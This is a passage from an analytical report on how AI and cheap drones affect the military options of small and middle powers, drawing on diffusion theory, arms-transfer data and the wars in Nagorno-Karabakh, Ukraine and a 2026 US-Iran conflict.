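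AI also has far more civilian uses than nuclear technology. The NPT offered states help with nuclear power if they accepted inspections. This bargain was workable because a state with a power station still needs to do much more work to make a bomb, and inspectors can watch for it enriching uranium or separating plutonium. A frontier model has no such intermediate steps, because the same model that writes a bank's software can also look for ways to break into it. A state that gives up frontier AI therefore gives up income and useful services as well as a weapon, while a state that acquires it may recover some of the cost.

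Renunciation is harder to check for AI than for nuclear weapons because a trained model is a file that can be copied. A warhead contains several kilograms of material that is difficult to make, and inspectors in South Africa could compare the uranium they found with the amount the country's enrichment plant should have produced. A government could delete a model in front of inspectors and keep another copy on a hidden drive. Copying also helps states that never had a programme, since they can download an open-weight model or steal a closed one.

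AI also goes out of date faster than nuclear weapons. A warhead designed in the 1980s can still destroy a city, however good the enemy's newest warheads are, which is why Preble and Ruiz can recommend a sufficient force instead of a superior one. A model that finds software flaws is useful only while it finds some that the other side hasn't already repaired, and a rival with a newer model may have repaired most of them. Some narrow military AI may stay useful for longer, such as a drone seeker that works against ships the enemy will be using for decades. But a general model that is good enough this year may not be good enough next year, so maintaining the capability largely means replacing the model.

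AI also has no equivalent of a nuclear test to show that a state has crossed a threshold. Seismographs abroad can detect a nuclear test, and a month after India's in 1974, 91 percent of the country's literate adults had heard of it. A company or government can train a powerful model without any comparable event and then decide whom to tell. That makes latency harder to use for bargaining, because a state can't easily show that it has stopped partway. Its rivals can't easily tell how far it has gone, so they may attack a harmless project or overlook a threatening one.

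## Studies of how weapons spread and who gains leverage from them

States with nuclear weapons don't sell them, so the history of nuclear weapons offers almost no evidence about buyers and sellers. Most other weapons are for sale, and a state that wants one can try to copy it or buy it. Scholars have studied how hard weapons are to copy and which states succeed. There is less research on what sellers gain besides money, though this would also matter to a middle power choosing a foreign AI supplier.

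### Money and organisational change

Britain's navy invented the aircraft carrier in 1918. It was also the best in the world at using battleships, and at first it valued carriers mainly for launching planes to spot targets for them. The American and Japanese navies had less invested in battleships, and realized that a carrier could be a floating airfield that attacked on its own.

Cases like this are the basis of adoption-capacity theory, which Horowitz (2010) set out in *The Diffusion of Military Power*. To adopt a new way of fighting, a state needs money for the technology and an organisation that can change how it recruits, trains and operates. The money needed depends on the unit cost and on whether civilian companies also make the underlying technology. Organisational change is hardest when an innovation disrupts what a force sees as its main job, or lowers the status of its leading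 officers, such as fighter pilots in an air force. A state that can't adopt the innovation may try to counter it, find an ally or move towards neutrality.

An expensive innovation that fits how militaries already operate should favour rich, established powers, while a cheap but disruptive one gives newcomers a chance. Carrier warfare is both expensive and disruptive, and the Soviet Union failed to master it despite decades of trying.

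Organisational capacity is hard to measure before a force has succeeded or failed. Horowitz used a group's age to measure its rigidity when he studied which terrorist groups took up suicide bombing. Andrea Gilli and Mauro Gilli argued in an exchange on the online forum H-Diplo/ISSF that size would be a better measure. If the same measures were applied to armies, a small, old army would count as rigid by age but flexible by size.

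Horowitz (2018) applied the theory to narrow AI in *Artificial Intelligence, International Competition, and the Balance of Power*. Training an advanced system takes a lot of computing hardware, which keeps poorer states out. A trained system is software, which needs much less computing power to run and spreads more easily. Civilian demand should also speed its spread, as it did with railways in the nineteenth century. But if the most useful military systems come from defence laboratories, the states that develop them will keep their lead for longer.

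Horowitz also distinguishes AI that helps people do their current jobs from AI that threatens those jobs. Project Maven, an American programme to analyse drone video automatically, was relatively easy to introduce because it took nothing away from high-status officers. Large swarms of cheap drones would be harder to introduce, since they could make crewed aircraft and their pilots less important.

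The table uses the theory to predict which kinds of AI small states and middle powers could adopt. The ratings are rough judgements and not Horowitz's own.

| Kind of AI | Money needed | Organisational change needed | Who could adopt it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Software that sorts drone video for analysts | Low | Little, because it speeds up an existing job | Almost any armed force |
| A rented general model that finds flaws in government software | Low | Moderate, because agencies need staff to make the repairs | Most states, while the supplier allows it |
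| Swarms of cheap drones in place of crewed aircraft | Moderate | Great, because pilots lose status and budgets | Threatened states with small or young air forces |
| A system that coordinates land, sea and air forces | High | Great | A few rich states |
| A national frontier model | Very high | Great, though mostly outside the armed forces | Hardly any middle power alone |

Video-sorting software is useful, but it won't give a small state much advantage over its neighbours if they can all get it too. Drone swarms offer a bigger advantage, because a stronger rival with a large fleet of crewed aircraft may be slow to give it up. One superpower could likewise be slower than the other to adopt new technology. In ChinaTalk's *AGI and the Future of Warfare*, one speaker worries that American companies will make the breakthroughs while China's government puts them to use faster.

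### Copying a battleship and copying a stealth fighter

In theory, a latecomer can save time and money by copying what works and skipping the failed experiments. Gilli and Gilli (2019) argue in *Why China Has Not Caught Up Yet* that this advantage has shrunk greatly because weapons have become more complex. A combat aircraft had hundreds of components in the 1930s and about 300,000 in the 2010s. A small fault in any of them can cause problems elsewhere in the aircraft. A stealth aircraft can become easier to detect by radar if three screw heads stick out by less than an eighth of an inch.

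To use a stolen design, a state needs what Gilli and Gilli call absorptive capacity, which includes laboratories, test facilities, skilled workers and experience from earlier projects. It also needs tacit knowledge, the know-how that people gain through practice and can't fully write down. More than 6,000 engineers worked on the American F-35 fighter, so even a defector could reveal only a fraction of what they collectively knew. The United States itself needed ten years and more than $90 million to reproduce a material for its nuclear warheads that it had last made in the 1980s, because it had kept few records and most of the experts had left.

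Gilli and Gilli test their argument on two rising powers. In 1906 Britain commissioned HMS *Dreadnought*, a battleship that made all earlier ones obsolete. Germany had little more than a decade of experience in building warships, and its navy had obstructed research on the turbines it now needed. Germany still had comparable ships within three to five years. At the Battle of Jutland in 1916, about 2.45 percent of British shells and 2.3 percent of German shells hit their targets.

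China began work on a stealth fighter in the late 1990s with far more help. Western aerospace companies had set up joint ventures there, and Chinese hackers took about 50 terabytes of data from Pentagon servers, including designs for American stealth fighters. China also spent some $22 billion on aircraft engines between 2010 and 2015. Its J-20 fighter entered service in 2017, about twenty years after the project began, roughly as long as the American F-22 had taken. Gilli and Gilli judged the J-20 inferior, with weak engines and a shape that radar could detect more easily from the sides and rear. Each J-20 cost an estimated $100 million to $120 million, against $143 million for an F-22. That is a saving of 16 to 30 percent, although Gilli and Gilli put it at 14 to 20 percent.

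Parts of this comparison rest on limited evidence. Little was publicly known about the J-20's radar and the software that combines data from its sensors, so Gilli and Gilli inferred problems with both from reported trouble with its flight controls. Their account also ends in early 2019, when China was still working on the aircraft's intended engine.

In The Diplomat's *From the Dreadnought to Modern Stealth* (2019), Robert Farley, who writes on military technology, questioned the choice of cases. The *Dreadnought* combined existing technologies, and Japan and the United States had thought of a battleship with only big guns before Britain did, whereas stealth required new research. Farley suggests that precision-guided munitions would be a better modern comparison, since they also combine existing technologies, and China seems to have mastered them better than stealth. If so, copying may have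 been easy in 1906 because of the kind of weapon rather than the period. China's rapidly growing missile forces, which Shugart (2026) cites in *The Risks of Downplaying China's Military*, fit Farley's explanation.

Farley also observed that China was ahead of every country except the United States in stealth. Gilli and Gilli replied in *China's Rise and Modern Military Technology* (The Diplomat, 2019) that China's position shows how slowly stealth has spread, even though its scientific principles date from the nineteenth century. Their reply is discouraging for middle powers, which have less money and fewer spies than China.

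Horowitz and Shahryar Pasandideh also responded to the article in a published exchange, *Correspondence* (Horowitz, Pasandideh and colleagues, 2019). Horowitz's theory already allowed for slow copying in some cases. In his 2018 article on AI, he gave stealth as an example of a complex, expensive and purely military technology that few states can imitate. On this view, the J-20 is weak evidence of how fast a technology with a large civilian market will spread.

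### The forecast that drone warfare would not spread

Gilli and Gilli had already made a similar argument about drones in *The Diffusion of Drone Warfare?* (2016), which examined surveillance drones, unmanned combat aircraft and loitering munitions (drones that circle over an area until they find a target, then dive into it). Even the United States, Britain, Germany and France had struggled to produce or adopt these systems, and Gilli and Gilli concluded that fears about their spread were "significantly exaggerated".

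*Are We Really Entering the Age of Drone Warfare?* (2016) summarises their reasons. A single high-end drone such as the American Reaper needs 300 to 600 skilled people on the ground and a satellite link, and a military communications satellite programme costs billions of dollars. In the 2003 Iraq War, the Global Hawk drone helped find and destroy 40 percent of Iraqi tanks while flying only 3 percent of surveillance missions, but it depended on command centres to process its pictures and on jets to attack what it found. Organisations also learn slowly. Israel had flown drones since the 1970s but worked out how to use them fully only after fighting Hezbollah in 2006.

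The forecast that drone warfare would not spread was wrong. Ukraine had seven domestic drone manufacturers before the war that began in 2022, and two years later it had at least eighty, according to Hung's *The Small-State Drone Advantage* (2024). In *Stealth and Scale* (2024), Horowitz and Schwartz write that weak powers have much better access to precise weapons than in the past, often at prices low enough to use them in large numbers.

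Gilli and Gilli were right that high-end drones need a large organisation behind them, but many of the drones that spread were small commercial models. A soldier can fly one with a makeshift explosive attached, without a satellite or a staff of hundreds. States that wanted larger drones could also get training, and sometimes pilots, from the seller. Poor states could therefore import part of the organisation that Gilli and Gilli thought they would have to build, though this made them dependent on the supplier.

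In *Droning On* (2017), Matthew Fuhrmann and Horowitz found that the threats a state faces influence whether it seeks drones, while its technological capacity influences which types it gets. Later work by Horowitz, Schwartz and Fuhrmann found that non-democracies had become more likely to acquire armed drones as China entered the export market. Threatened states are also more likely to end up in conflicts, so simply comparing states with and without drones could hide a deterrent effect.

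Hung's master's thesis tested whether combat drones keep small states out of conflict, using pairs of states between 2000 and 2020. With other factors held constant, drones were associated with a 0.9-point increase in the chance of conflict, well within the margin of error. The test could easily have missed a deterrent effect because Hung counted a state as having drones only once it had used them in a conflict. A state whose new drones deterred every enemy would have counted as having none.

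Hung also found that pairs in which a small state had drones were about 25 percentage points less likely to have a formal alliance, and suggests that drones may let small states manage without a strong protector. The evidence for this is weak. The alliance data end in 2012, before most small states had used combat drones. They also show only whether the two states in a pair were allied with each other, so a state with drones and no alliance with its rival could still need a protector as much as ever.

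### What a seller gains besides the price

In November 2019 the Government of National Accord in Libya, which was losing ground to General Khalifa Haftar's forces, offered Turkey concessions on offshore oil and gas deposits in return for Bayraktar TB2 drones. Turkey sent the drones along with pilots, training and equipment to jam or deceive enemy radios and radar. The government's forces then drove back the attack on Tripoli, and Haftar's side signed a ceasefire. Turkey became the government's main military backer, and the government came to rely on Turkish equipment, training and ways of fighting.

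Buying the drones was probably a good decision, since the likely alternative was defeat. The threat of defeat also gave Turkey the bargaining power to ask for so much, even before the buyer depended on its drones. A state that arranges its supplies in peacetime should get better terms.

The arms-transfer database of the Stockholm International Peace Research Institute (SIPRI) contains 294 transfers of military drones between 2001 and 2023. The United States, Israel, China, Turkey and Iran made 275 of them, or about 94 percent. Few sellers means that each may have some power over its customers, and sellers in such markets have three common ways to increase it:

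- **Bundling** means selling related equipment along with the drone, often at a discount. The equipment works best with the same seller's products.
- **Lock-in** makes it costly to change supplier, for example through long training and maintenance contracts.
- **Predatory pricing** means charging so little that competitors leave the market, and giving up profit now for influence later.

SIPRI's older work on arms suppliers also distinguishes three types of exporter. A hegemonic exporter wants influence over its buyers and may use all three methods. It also tries to stop buyers from using its weapons in ways that would embarrass it or drag it into a war. An industrial exporter wants profit and a foothold in the buyer's market, so it favours joint production and worries less about politics. A restrictive exporter sells mainly to close allies and has little need to win them over.

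The table shows how often each country's drone transfers came with certain other deals with the same buyer, at the same time or within three years. The last row gives the type that best describes each exporter's overall behaviour.

| | United States | Israel | Turkey | China | Iran |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Drone transfers | 82 | 101 | 42 | 39 | 11 |
| With electronic warfare equipment | 43% | 30% | 83% | 51% | 36% |
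| With joint production or investment | 2% | 36% | 38% | 15% | 36% |
| Closest type | Restrictive | Industrial | Hegemonic | Hegemonic | Partly hegemonic |

Turkey also sold counter-drone systems to every country that bought its drones, and China sold them to 85 percent of its drone customers. The other three suppliers sold them to half of their drone customers or fewer. Turkey offered training with 24 percent of its transfers, compared with about 2 percent for the United States and Israel.

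The exporter types fit the evidence only loosely. Joint production is supposed to mark an industrial exporter, but Turkey and Iran offered it about as often as Israel. The United States looks restrictive because it rarely offered training or joint production, yet in 60 percent of cases it also sold the same buyer crewed aircraft, which would look like bundling if Turkey had done it. More than half of American transfers went to states outside NATO, although some of those states were also allies. Statistical tests that control for the buyer's military budget and form of government show differences between sellers on only some measures, and eight of the 35 tests gave clear results.

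Pakistan has bought drones from both China and Turkey. Between 2011 and 2019 China sold it 113 drones of three kinds, including 48 ordered in 2018 at a steep discount. China can sell drones for 50 to 75 percent less than similar American models. It also offered Pakistan joint production, radar and electronic warfare equipment. Pakistan used Chinese technology to develop its own Burraq drone. But it needed Chinese AR-1 missiles for its Chinese CH-4 drones, even though the missiles often failed.

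Pakistan grew dissatisfied and turned to Turkey, which sold it TB2 drones in 2021 and the newer Akinci in 2022, at prices that matched or beat China's. Turkey also promised not to sell the same drones to Pakistan's rival, India. This gave Pakistan a second supplier, but one with its own restrictions. Only Turkish companies make the guided rockets that fit some Turkish drones, and buyers depend on Turkey for optics repairs and frequent updates to the AI software that improves the weapons' accuracy. Turkish officials have described end-use agreements, GPS trackers and a "kill switch" that could stop buyers from using exported drones against Turkey.

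China, by contrast, has not clearly shown that it can disable drones after selling them, though there are unproven allegations that it can. It has tightened its rules on how buyers may use them and cut off supplies to countries at war, including Ukraine.

Follow-on sales show that sellers are building relationships that could give them leverage, but not that a seller later demanded something and got it. Two governments may sign a training agreement because they were already friends, and a buyer may choose a radar because it is the best available. Controlling for earlier defence agreements did not change the main results, but the data on those agreements stop in 2010. Buyers have some power too, as Pakistan showed when it brought in Turkey. A proper test would need a list of the demands sellers made after a sale, including those buyers refused. Sechser and Fuhrmann compiled such a list for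 military threats, but demands between friendly governments are usually private.

The 294 transfers also exclude small commercial drones and loitering munitions, which have no reliable sales records. Buyers of those cheaper weapons may be much freer to change supplier.

### Software that copies and services that stop

Gilli and Gilli's argument about copying applies poorly to a trained AI model. Building a stealth fighter from stolen plans still requires years of experience. A model's parameters, however, are the finished product and already incorporate the developers' tacit knowledge, so someone who steals them can run the model without understanding how the developers made it.

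Tacit knowledge becomes important again when a stolen model goes out of date, because the thief does not have the team that built it, and that team is already training the next one. A state that relies on copying could therefore stay fairly close to the frontier, but only while there were new models to copy.

A model is also only one part of a weapon. Gilli and Gilli expected AI to be hard to use in weapons because states would need experience in many fields and would have to learn by trial and error. That seems right for a crewed fighter or a submarine. A cheap drone with a camera and software that recognises ships is closer to Farley's precision-guided munitions, because most of the parts already exist. The small coastal state could plausibly assemble such drones itself, even though it could not build a stealth fighter.

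Adoption-capacity theory applies better to AI. Downloading or renting a model removes much of the cost of entry but does not reduce organisational resistance. An agency can rent a model that finds a thousand flaws in its software and still be no safer if it has only three people to repair them.

AI suppliers can use much the same methods as arms exporters, such as offering discounts, bundling models with cloud computing and training a ministry's staff on their own tools. But they have more power to withdraw what they have sold. If Turkey stopped supporting a buyer's drones but didn't use a kill switch, the drones could keep flying until the rockets and spare parts ran out. A rented AI model stops working as soon as the supplier closes the account, as foreign users of Anthropic's Mythos found in 2026.

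Changing AI suppliers can be easier than changing drone suppliers. A drone built for one country's rockets may not carry another's, while a well-designed computer system can often switch to a different AI model with modest changes. But Pakistan could use competition between China and Turkey to bargain because both made drones that were good enough, whereas a government that needs the best AI has mostly American companies to choose from, and a single order from Washington could apply to all of them.

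## What recent wars between states show

Arms-transfer records show who owns military drones, but not how well the drones work against an enemy trying to stop them. Three wars between states provide better evidence: Azerbaijan's war with Armenia in 2020, Russia's invasion of Ukraine since 2022, and the war between the United States and Iran that began in February 2026. Most of the drones in the first two had human pilots, although people often describe all three as AI wars. The table groups the main systems by how much of the work software does.

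| System | Who or what chooses the target | Who or what steers at the end |
|---|---|---|
| Bayraktar TB2 drone | An operator watching its camera | A guided bomb that follows the operator's laser |
| Harop loitering munition | A radar detector on board, or an operator | The detector or the operator |
| Ordinary first-person-view (FPV) drone | A pilot watching live video | The pilot |
| FPV drone with AI terminal guidance | The pilot | Software that follows the target in the camera picture |
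| Frontier model at a headquarters | Officers, who may use the model's analysis | Nothing, because the model is not on the weapon |

The Harop was the most autonomous of Azerbaijan's main weapons in 2020. According to EVN Report, an Armenian magazine, it can home in on radar signals by itself or let an operator steer it by camera. Homing in on radar signals is a decades-old technique that needs no machine learning, so the 2020 war is mostly evidence about remotely piloted aircraft.

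### Azerbaijan and Armenia in 2020

Nagorno-Karabakh is internationally recognised as part of Azerbaijan, but Armenians had controlled it since a war in the early 1990s. Azerbaijan attacked on 27 September 2020. After 44 days Armenia accepted a truce that Russia negotiated and gave up much of the territory it had held.

Azerbaijan had used oil and gas money to prepare for the war. Its defence budget was similar to Armenia's in 2000, but by 2020 Azerbaijan was spending $2.2 billion a year and Armenia $638 million. *Why Drones Have Not Revolutionized War* (Calcara and Gilli, 2022) lists 240 loitering munitions and 36 surveillance drones that Azerbaijan got from Israel. Azerbaijan also bought Turkish TB2 drones a few months before the war. The Royal Australian Air Force puts the price of a TB2 at about $5 million, so a government could buy at least twenty for the price of one Chinese J-20 stealth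 fighter.

Azerbaijan fitted old An-2 biplanes with remote controls and flew them towards the front as bait. When Armenian crews switched on their radars to track the biplanes, they revealed their positions, and loitering munitions attacked them. Turkish electronic warfare equipment blinded many of the radars that still worked. TB2 drones could then find and attack targets behind the front line.

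Hecht (2022), in *Drones in the Nagorno-Karabakh War*, analysed photographs and videos of destroyed Armenian equipment. Drones had definitely destroyed 563 of the items shown, about three quarters of the total. Of those 563, 38 percent were artillery, 28 percent were trucks, and 22 percent were tanks and other armoured vehicles. The drones did most of their damage behind the front, to the guns, reserves and supplies that Armenian troops depended on.

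That is about 13 items a day, or 22 if drones accounted for three quarters of everything Azerbaijan's president claimed. Azerbaijan's infantry still had to fight hard, and at least 2,900 Azerbaijani soldiers died, compared with almost 4,000 Armenians dead or missing.

European Security & Defence (2021) called the Nagorno-Karabakh war the first modern war decided mainly by unmanned weapons. Sceptics give more weight to Armenia's weak air defence. Most of its missile systems were Soviet-era models, and according to CSIS's *The Air and Missile War in Nagorno-Karabakh*, Azerbaijan's TB2 drones flew too high for them. Hecht estimates that Armenia had only six launchers of the one type that could threaten the drones, and it deployed them singly instead of having them cover each other. A Russian jamming system disrupted Azerbaijan's drones, but only for four days.

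The same Turkish drones did much worse against better defences. By mid-2020 the Libyan government that had traded oil and gas concessions for TB2s had lost 22 of its 24 drones, as Calcara and Gilli report. Fog kept drones out of the most important battle in Nagorno-Karabakh, which was fought over the city of Shusha. About 400 Azerbaijani special forces marched for five days through forests and ravines to reach the city. They fought some 2,000 Armenian troops in the streets and took it, and Armenia then gave in.

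Andrea and Mauro Gilli, who worked on this study, had earlier forecast that drone warfare would not spread, so they had a reputation to defend. But Hecht, using different evidence, similarly concludes that Azerbaijan needed the drones to win and could not have won with them alone. The drones probably also helped indirectly at Shusha, because by then they had been destroying Armenian guns and supplies for six weeks. For a government deciding whether to buy drones, the weakness of Armenia's defences matters more than whether the drones are called "decisive", because that government's enemy may be better prepared.

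Azerbaijan was also the richer side, and Turkey supplied equipment, advice and, by some accounts, commanders for the drone campaign. Its victory is therefore poor evidence that drones help weak states resist strong ones, but better evidence that they make airpower more affordable. Hecht thinks a good conventional air force would have done at least as well, but Azerbaijan could not afford one. Russia Matters likewise describes drones as cheap airpower for small and middle powers, and adds that they are spreading faster than the defences against them.

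### Drones by the million in Ukraine

Ukraine is a better test of what cheap drones can do for the weaker side. In July 2026 President Volodymyr Zelensky said the country was making 10 million drones a year and aimed to make 20 million (Struck-Feshchenko, *Zelensky Says Ukraine Produces 10 Million Drones a Year*, 2026). A Ukrainian serviceman and former member of parliament put the figure for first-person-view (FPV) drones alone at 8 to 9 million (UA.NEWS, *Ukraine could produce up to 9 million FPV drones this year*, 2026). Russia is not far behind. Ukraine's defence ministry believes Russia planned to make more than 7 million FPV drones in 2026, 3 million more than the year before, and to expand its drone forces from 101,000 to 165,500 people (Portal Obronny, *Bezzałogowy wyścig zbrojeń. Rosja planuje wyprodukować 7 mln dronów*, 2026).

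By Ukraine's count, drones caused about 70 percent of Russian losses in September 2026, or 32,739 of the 46,230 soldiers killed or seriously wounded. Ukraine says units record each hit on video and a government technology agency checks it, according to The Kyiv Independent's *302,000 Russian soldiers killed or wounded by Ukrainian drones since January* (2026). Units earn points for verified hits and exchange them for more drones and equipment. A former Ukrainian defence official at a Kyiv research centre estimates drones' share of Russian losses at 70 to 80 percent, according to The Kyiv Independent's *Russian losses to Ukrainian drones surge in early October, Madyar says* (2026).

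The videos are better evidence than most wartime claims, but they may exaggerate the drones' share. A drone films its own attack, while an artillery crew may never see who its shells hit. The points system also gives drone units a reason to claim a soldier someone else had already wounded. Even so, Russia's behaviour fits the claim that drones dominate the front. It has largely stopped using tanks in assaults, because drones can hit anything that moves within about 20 kilometres of the line.

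Ukraine's Unmanned Systems Forces, which fly only part of the country's drones, published detailed figures for autumn 2026. UNIAN's *Unmanned Systems Forces Set a Record* (2026) reports 435,700 strike missions, 188,145 targets hit and 50,289 Russian soldiers killed or wounded. That is 43 hits per 100 missions and almost nine missions per casualty. The commander put the average cost of a casualty at $1,050, which would mean that a strike mission cost about $120, a tenth of the usual price of an FPV drone. Some missions use drones that drop bombs and return, which lowers the average, but the commander's figure probably also omits substantial costs, such as those of attacks on vehicles and the pay of each pilot's support staff.

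The front in Ukraine has nearly stopped moving. HotNews.ro's *Șeful armatei ucrainene, despre situația pe front* (2026) cites calculations by the news agency AFP that Russia gained about 400 square kilometres a month in 2025 but only 10.5 a month from May 2026. Drones are the most obvious explanation, but Russian troops also lost access to Starlink in February.

### What AI adds to a drone

An ordinary FPV drone needs a radio link to its pilot, and the link often fails in the last few hundred metres, where the drone is low and close to the enemy's jammers. With AI terminal guidance, the pilot picks a target while the link still works. Software then tracks the target's shape from one camera frame to the next and steers the drone into it. The pilot still decides whether to attack, and the software flies only the final seconds. It can lose a target in smoke or behind trees, and it doesn't protect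 the drone from nets or shotguns. Controlling the drone through a trailing fibre-optic cable also defeats jamming without AI, but the cable adds weight and limits where the drone can fly.

*Modeling the Lethality of Small Attack Drones and Loitering Munitions* (Small Wars Journal, 2026) provides a way to estimate what such guidance is worth. Its model multiplies the probabilities that a drone gets through each stage of an attack. In the model, an FPV drone disables an armoured vehicle 50 percent of the time if the enemy has no countermeasures, and 19 percent of the time if the enemy uses jamming, interceptors and added armour. At $1,200 a drone, disabling one vehicle therefore costs an average of $2,400 without countermeasures and about $6,300 with them.

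That model can be extended to AI guidance. If guidance restored the full 50 percent against a well-defended enemy, an army would break even at an added price of about $1,950 per drone. If guidance recovered only half the lost effectiveness, the break-even amount would be about $980. The second figure is more realistic because armour and interceptors cause some of the loss. Guidance would also reduce the need for pilots, who are scarce and usually fly one drone at a time.

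The model's inputs are informed guesses and may be too generous. Ukrainian operators told its author that they need 10 to 15 FPV drones to stop a heavily protected vehicle, a success rate of 7 to 10 percent per drone. Even so, those drones together cost less than $20,000, while one high-end loitering munition costs about $41,000.

None of this requires a frontier model, and data may be the most valuable input. Ukraine has video of hundreds of thousands of attacks, including failed ones, and has agreed to let British companies use battlefield data to develop AI for drone swarms.

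### How long an advantage lasts

In the first months of Russia's invasion, Ukraine's TB2 drones destroyed Russian vehicles and supplies, until Russia organised its air defences and the TB2s became too easy to shoot down. Both armies then turned to small, disposable drones. The cycle of weapon and countermeasure has since become faster.

*A war of drones* (Harasym, Kelm and Holovinskyi, 2026) tracks Russia's long-range drone attacks through 2026. Ukraine had been building small interceptor drones that ram the attacking drones or explode beside them. Interceptor flights rose by nearly 55 percent between February and March, and by May the interceptors had destroyed more than 3,500 drones. Russia launched 2,500 drones in one week that month, but then its attacks declined. In June it sent about 350 jet-powered drones, which are harder for the interceptors to catch, and in July 1,500. Ukraine's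 interception rate fell, and its manufacturers had to start again with faster designs. American speed limits on satellite-linked drones made the problem worse.

So Ukraine's advantage lasted a few months. By December, Ukraine was stopping 80 percent of jet drones, according to its commander-in-chief, still a lower share than for ordinary drones. Russia evidently expects jet drones to remain useful. Zelensky, citing Russian documents, said that Russia planned to spend $12 billion on jet-powered drones and loitering munitions in 2027 (Fratsyvir, 2026, *Russia plans to spend $12 billion on jet-powered drones, loitering munitions*).

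This is a serious problem for a state that stockpiles drones. Ukraine can respond because its engineers hear from the front every day and its factories can change a design quickly. A country at peace has no such feedback. It would probably do better to buy a modest number of drones, keep production lines open and practise changing the design, though it would then have few drones on the first day of a war.

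### Strikes deep inside Russia

In 2026 Ukraine made nearly 500 strikes on targets more than 500 kilometres away, according to data from the conflict monitor ACLED in Arab News' *Ukrainian long-range strikes spreading across globe* (2026). That was more than in the first four years of the war combined. By August Ukraine was making about 300 long-range drones a day and planned to reach 1,000, as Militarnyi reported in *Ukraine Plans to Launch 1,000 Long-Range Drones Per Day Against Russia* (2026).

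Oil and gas sites were the main target. Militarnyi's *Deep Strikes in November* (2026) calculates that the month's attacks affected about 60 percent of Russia's refining capacity. Output fell by less, to around 30 percent below the previous year's level, according to an analysis in Fakti.bg's *The New York Times* (2026). Both figures can be true because a refinery that loses one unit to a drone can keep running the others and repair the damage.

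These strikes have hurt Russia's economy, but it is less clear whether they have weakened its army. Kyrylo Budanov, who heads Zelensky's office, said long-range strikes could not win the war alone. Elbridge Colby, a senior Pentagon official, argued that they were not stopping the Russian offensive. European officials defend the campaign as a way to make Moscow negotiate from a weaker position. This is an attempt at compellence, but so far Russia has not ended the war or withdrawn from the land it holds.

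### What Ukraine gained

Ukraine has survived as an independent state, and drones have been a large part of the reason since 2024. In the first months of the war, it relied instead on artillery, portable missiles and Russian mistakes. It had only a handful of drone manufacturers when Russia's attack on Kyiv failed in spring 2022.

Ukraine has also inflicted heavy losses on Russia. The commander of Ukraine's drone forces claimed that from December 2025 drones were killing or disabling Russian soldiers faster than Russia could recruit them (The Kyiv Independent, *Ukrainian drones killing Russian troops faster than Moscow can replace them*, 2026). Yet he did not expect the war to end soon, and a year later Russia was still attacking.

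Ukraine can now also offer its allies drones. The Pentagon has ordered 1,320 Ukrainian FPV drones, and in July 2026 Ukraine issued its first export licence for finished combat drones. Zelensky signed drone agreements with Qatar, Saudi Arabia and the United Arab Emirates during the Iran war, although Expansión's *Ucrania convierte los drones en una industria que redefine su guerra* (2026) calls the details murky.

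Ukraine's drones have not given it control over the peace talks. In November 2026 American and Russian negotiators widened the agenda to include Europe's security arrangements, against the wishes of European leaders, according to The Korea Times' *Ukraine launches nearly 1,200 drones at Russia* (2026). On the Friday when Ukraine completed one of its largest drone attacks, Russian strikes caused power cuts in about half of Ukraine's regions. In early December Russian drones killed at least six people and injured more than 50 around Kyiv, according to The Kyiv Independent's *Ukraine war latest* (2026). Millions of drones have helped Ukraine hold its front line, but they have not made its cities safe or recovered most of its lost territory.

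### What it costs to stop a drone

A cost-exchange ratio compares what a defender spends to destroy a weapon with what the attacker spent on it. An attack drone might cost $41,000, the price of the loitering munition above and within the usual range of estimates for Russia's long-range Shahed drones. A missile for the Patriot air defence system costs roughly $4 million, according to US Army budget documents. An interceptor drone costs less than $2,000, according to a Ukrainian foundation cited in *Ukraine's drone production jumps 370% in 2026, says defense ministry* (Powers, 2026).

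The table assumes that a Patriot missile always hits its target and that one in three interceptor drones does. The last row is a guess at what a faster interceptor might cost.

| Defender's weapon | Price | Cost per drone destroyed | Defender's cost for each $1 of attack drone |
|---|---|---|---|
| Patriot missile | $4,000,000 | $4,000,000 | $98 |
| Interceptor drone | $2,000 | $6,000 | $0.15 |
| Faster interceptor drone | $10,000 | $30,000 | $0.73 |

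A defender facing 100 attack drones worth $4.1 million would spend $400 million on missiles or $600,000 on interceptor drones. The interceptor drones would still cost less than their targets if only one in twenty hit. Jet-powered attack drones narrow this advantage because the defender has to buy faster interceptors, although they presumably cost the attacker more too.

The ratio leaves out the damage drones would do. A $4 million missile is worth firing to save a $50 million power station, but not an empty warehouse. If 20 of 100 drones get past a defender's cheap interceptors and each does $1 million of damage, the defender loses $20 million, far more than it spent on the interceptors. Cheap interceptors help mainly because they make ordinary buildings worth defending and save the few missiles for ballistic attacks. The defender also has to pay for radars and for crews on standby every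 night.

The size of each side's budget also matters. If Russia can spend four times as much on drones as Ukraine can spend on stopping them, and each drone costs as much to stop as to build, Ukraine will run out of money first. A small state facing a rich neighbour needs to stop each drone for well below what the drone costs.

### The United States and Iran in 2026

The Iran war is the only one of the three in which a military is known to have used frontier AI widely. Gupta describes it as the first conflict in which the American armed forces used such systems on this scale. To judge how much the models helped, an outsider would need to compare the speed and accuracy of strikes planned with and without them, and the Pentagon has good reason to keep those figures secret. The United States also had far better aircraft, satellites and missiles than Iran, so an American success would be weak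 evidence that AI helped.

In March, during the war, the Pentagon declared Anthropic a risk to its supply chain because the company wanted to keep its model Claude from being used for mass surveillance of Americans or for fully autonomous weapons. OpenAI offered a replacement within hours. Anthropic sued and won a temporary injunction from one court, while another refused to suspend the Pentagon's decision. By May the Pentagon had agreements with seven companies, including OpenAI, Google and Microsoft, to run frontier AI on its classified networks.

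The US government could change suppliers quickly because several frontier developers are under its jurisdiction. A middle power that rents a model for military planning has no such authority over its suppliers, and it would be less likely than Anthropic to win in an American court.

Iran's cheap drones and missiles did not deter the attack on it, although Washington knew about them because Iranian Shaheds had been hitting Ukraine for more than three years. The weapons did let Iran extend the damage to America's partners, including through strikes on Gulf data centres. They also created demand for cheap defences. President Trump publicly doubted that Ukraine's experience with drones was useful, yet the United States deployed Ukrainian anti-drone technology at an air base in Saudi Arabia.

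It is hard to say how much more Iran achieved. At the White House's request, the satellite company Planet Labs stopped publishing most of its pictures of Iran and the surrounding region, so independent researchers lost one of the best ways to check what either side had hit.

### Giving credit to one technology

Governments' wartime totals tend to be inflated. Armenia said it had shot down 264 drones in 2020, about ten times the 26 that photographs confirm. Azerbaijan claimed 61 Armenian air defence targets on 7 October and cut the total to 27 two days later. Photographs give only a minimum because some wrecks go unrecorded, so the true number usually lies between the photographic count and the government's claim.

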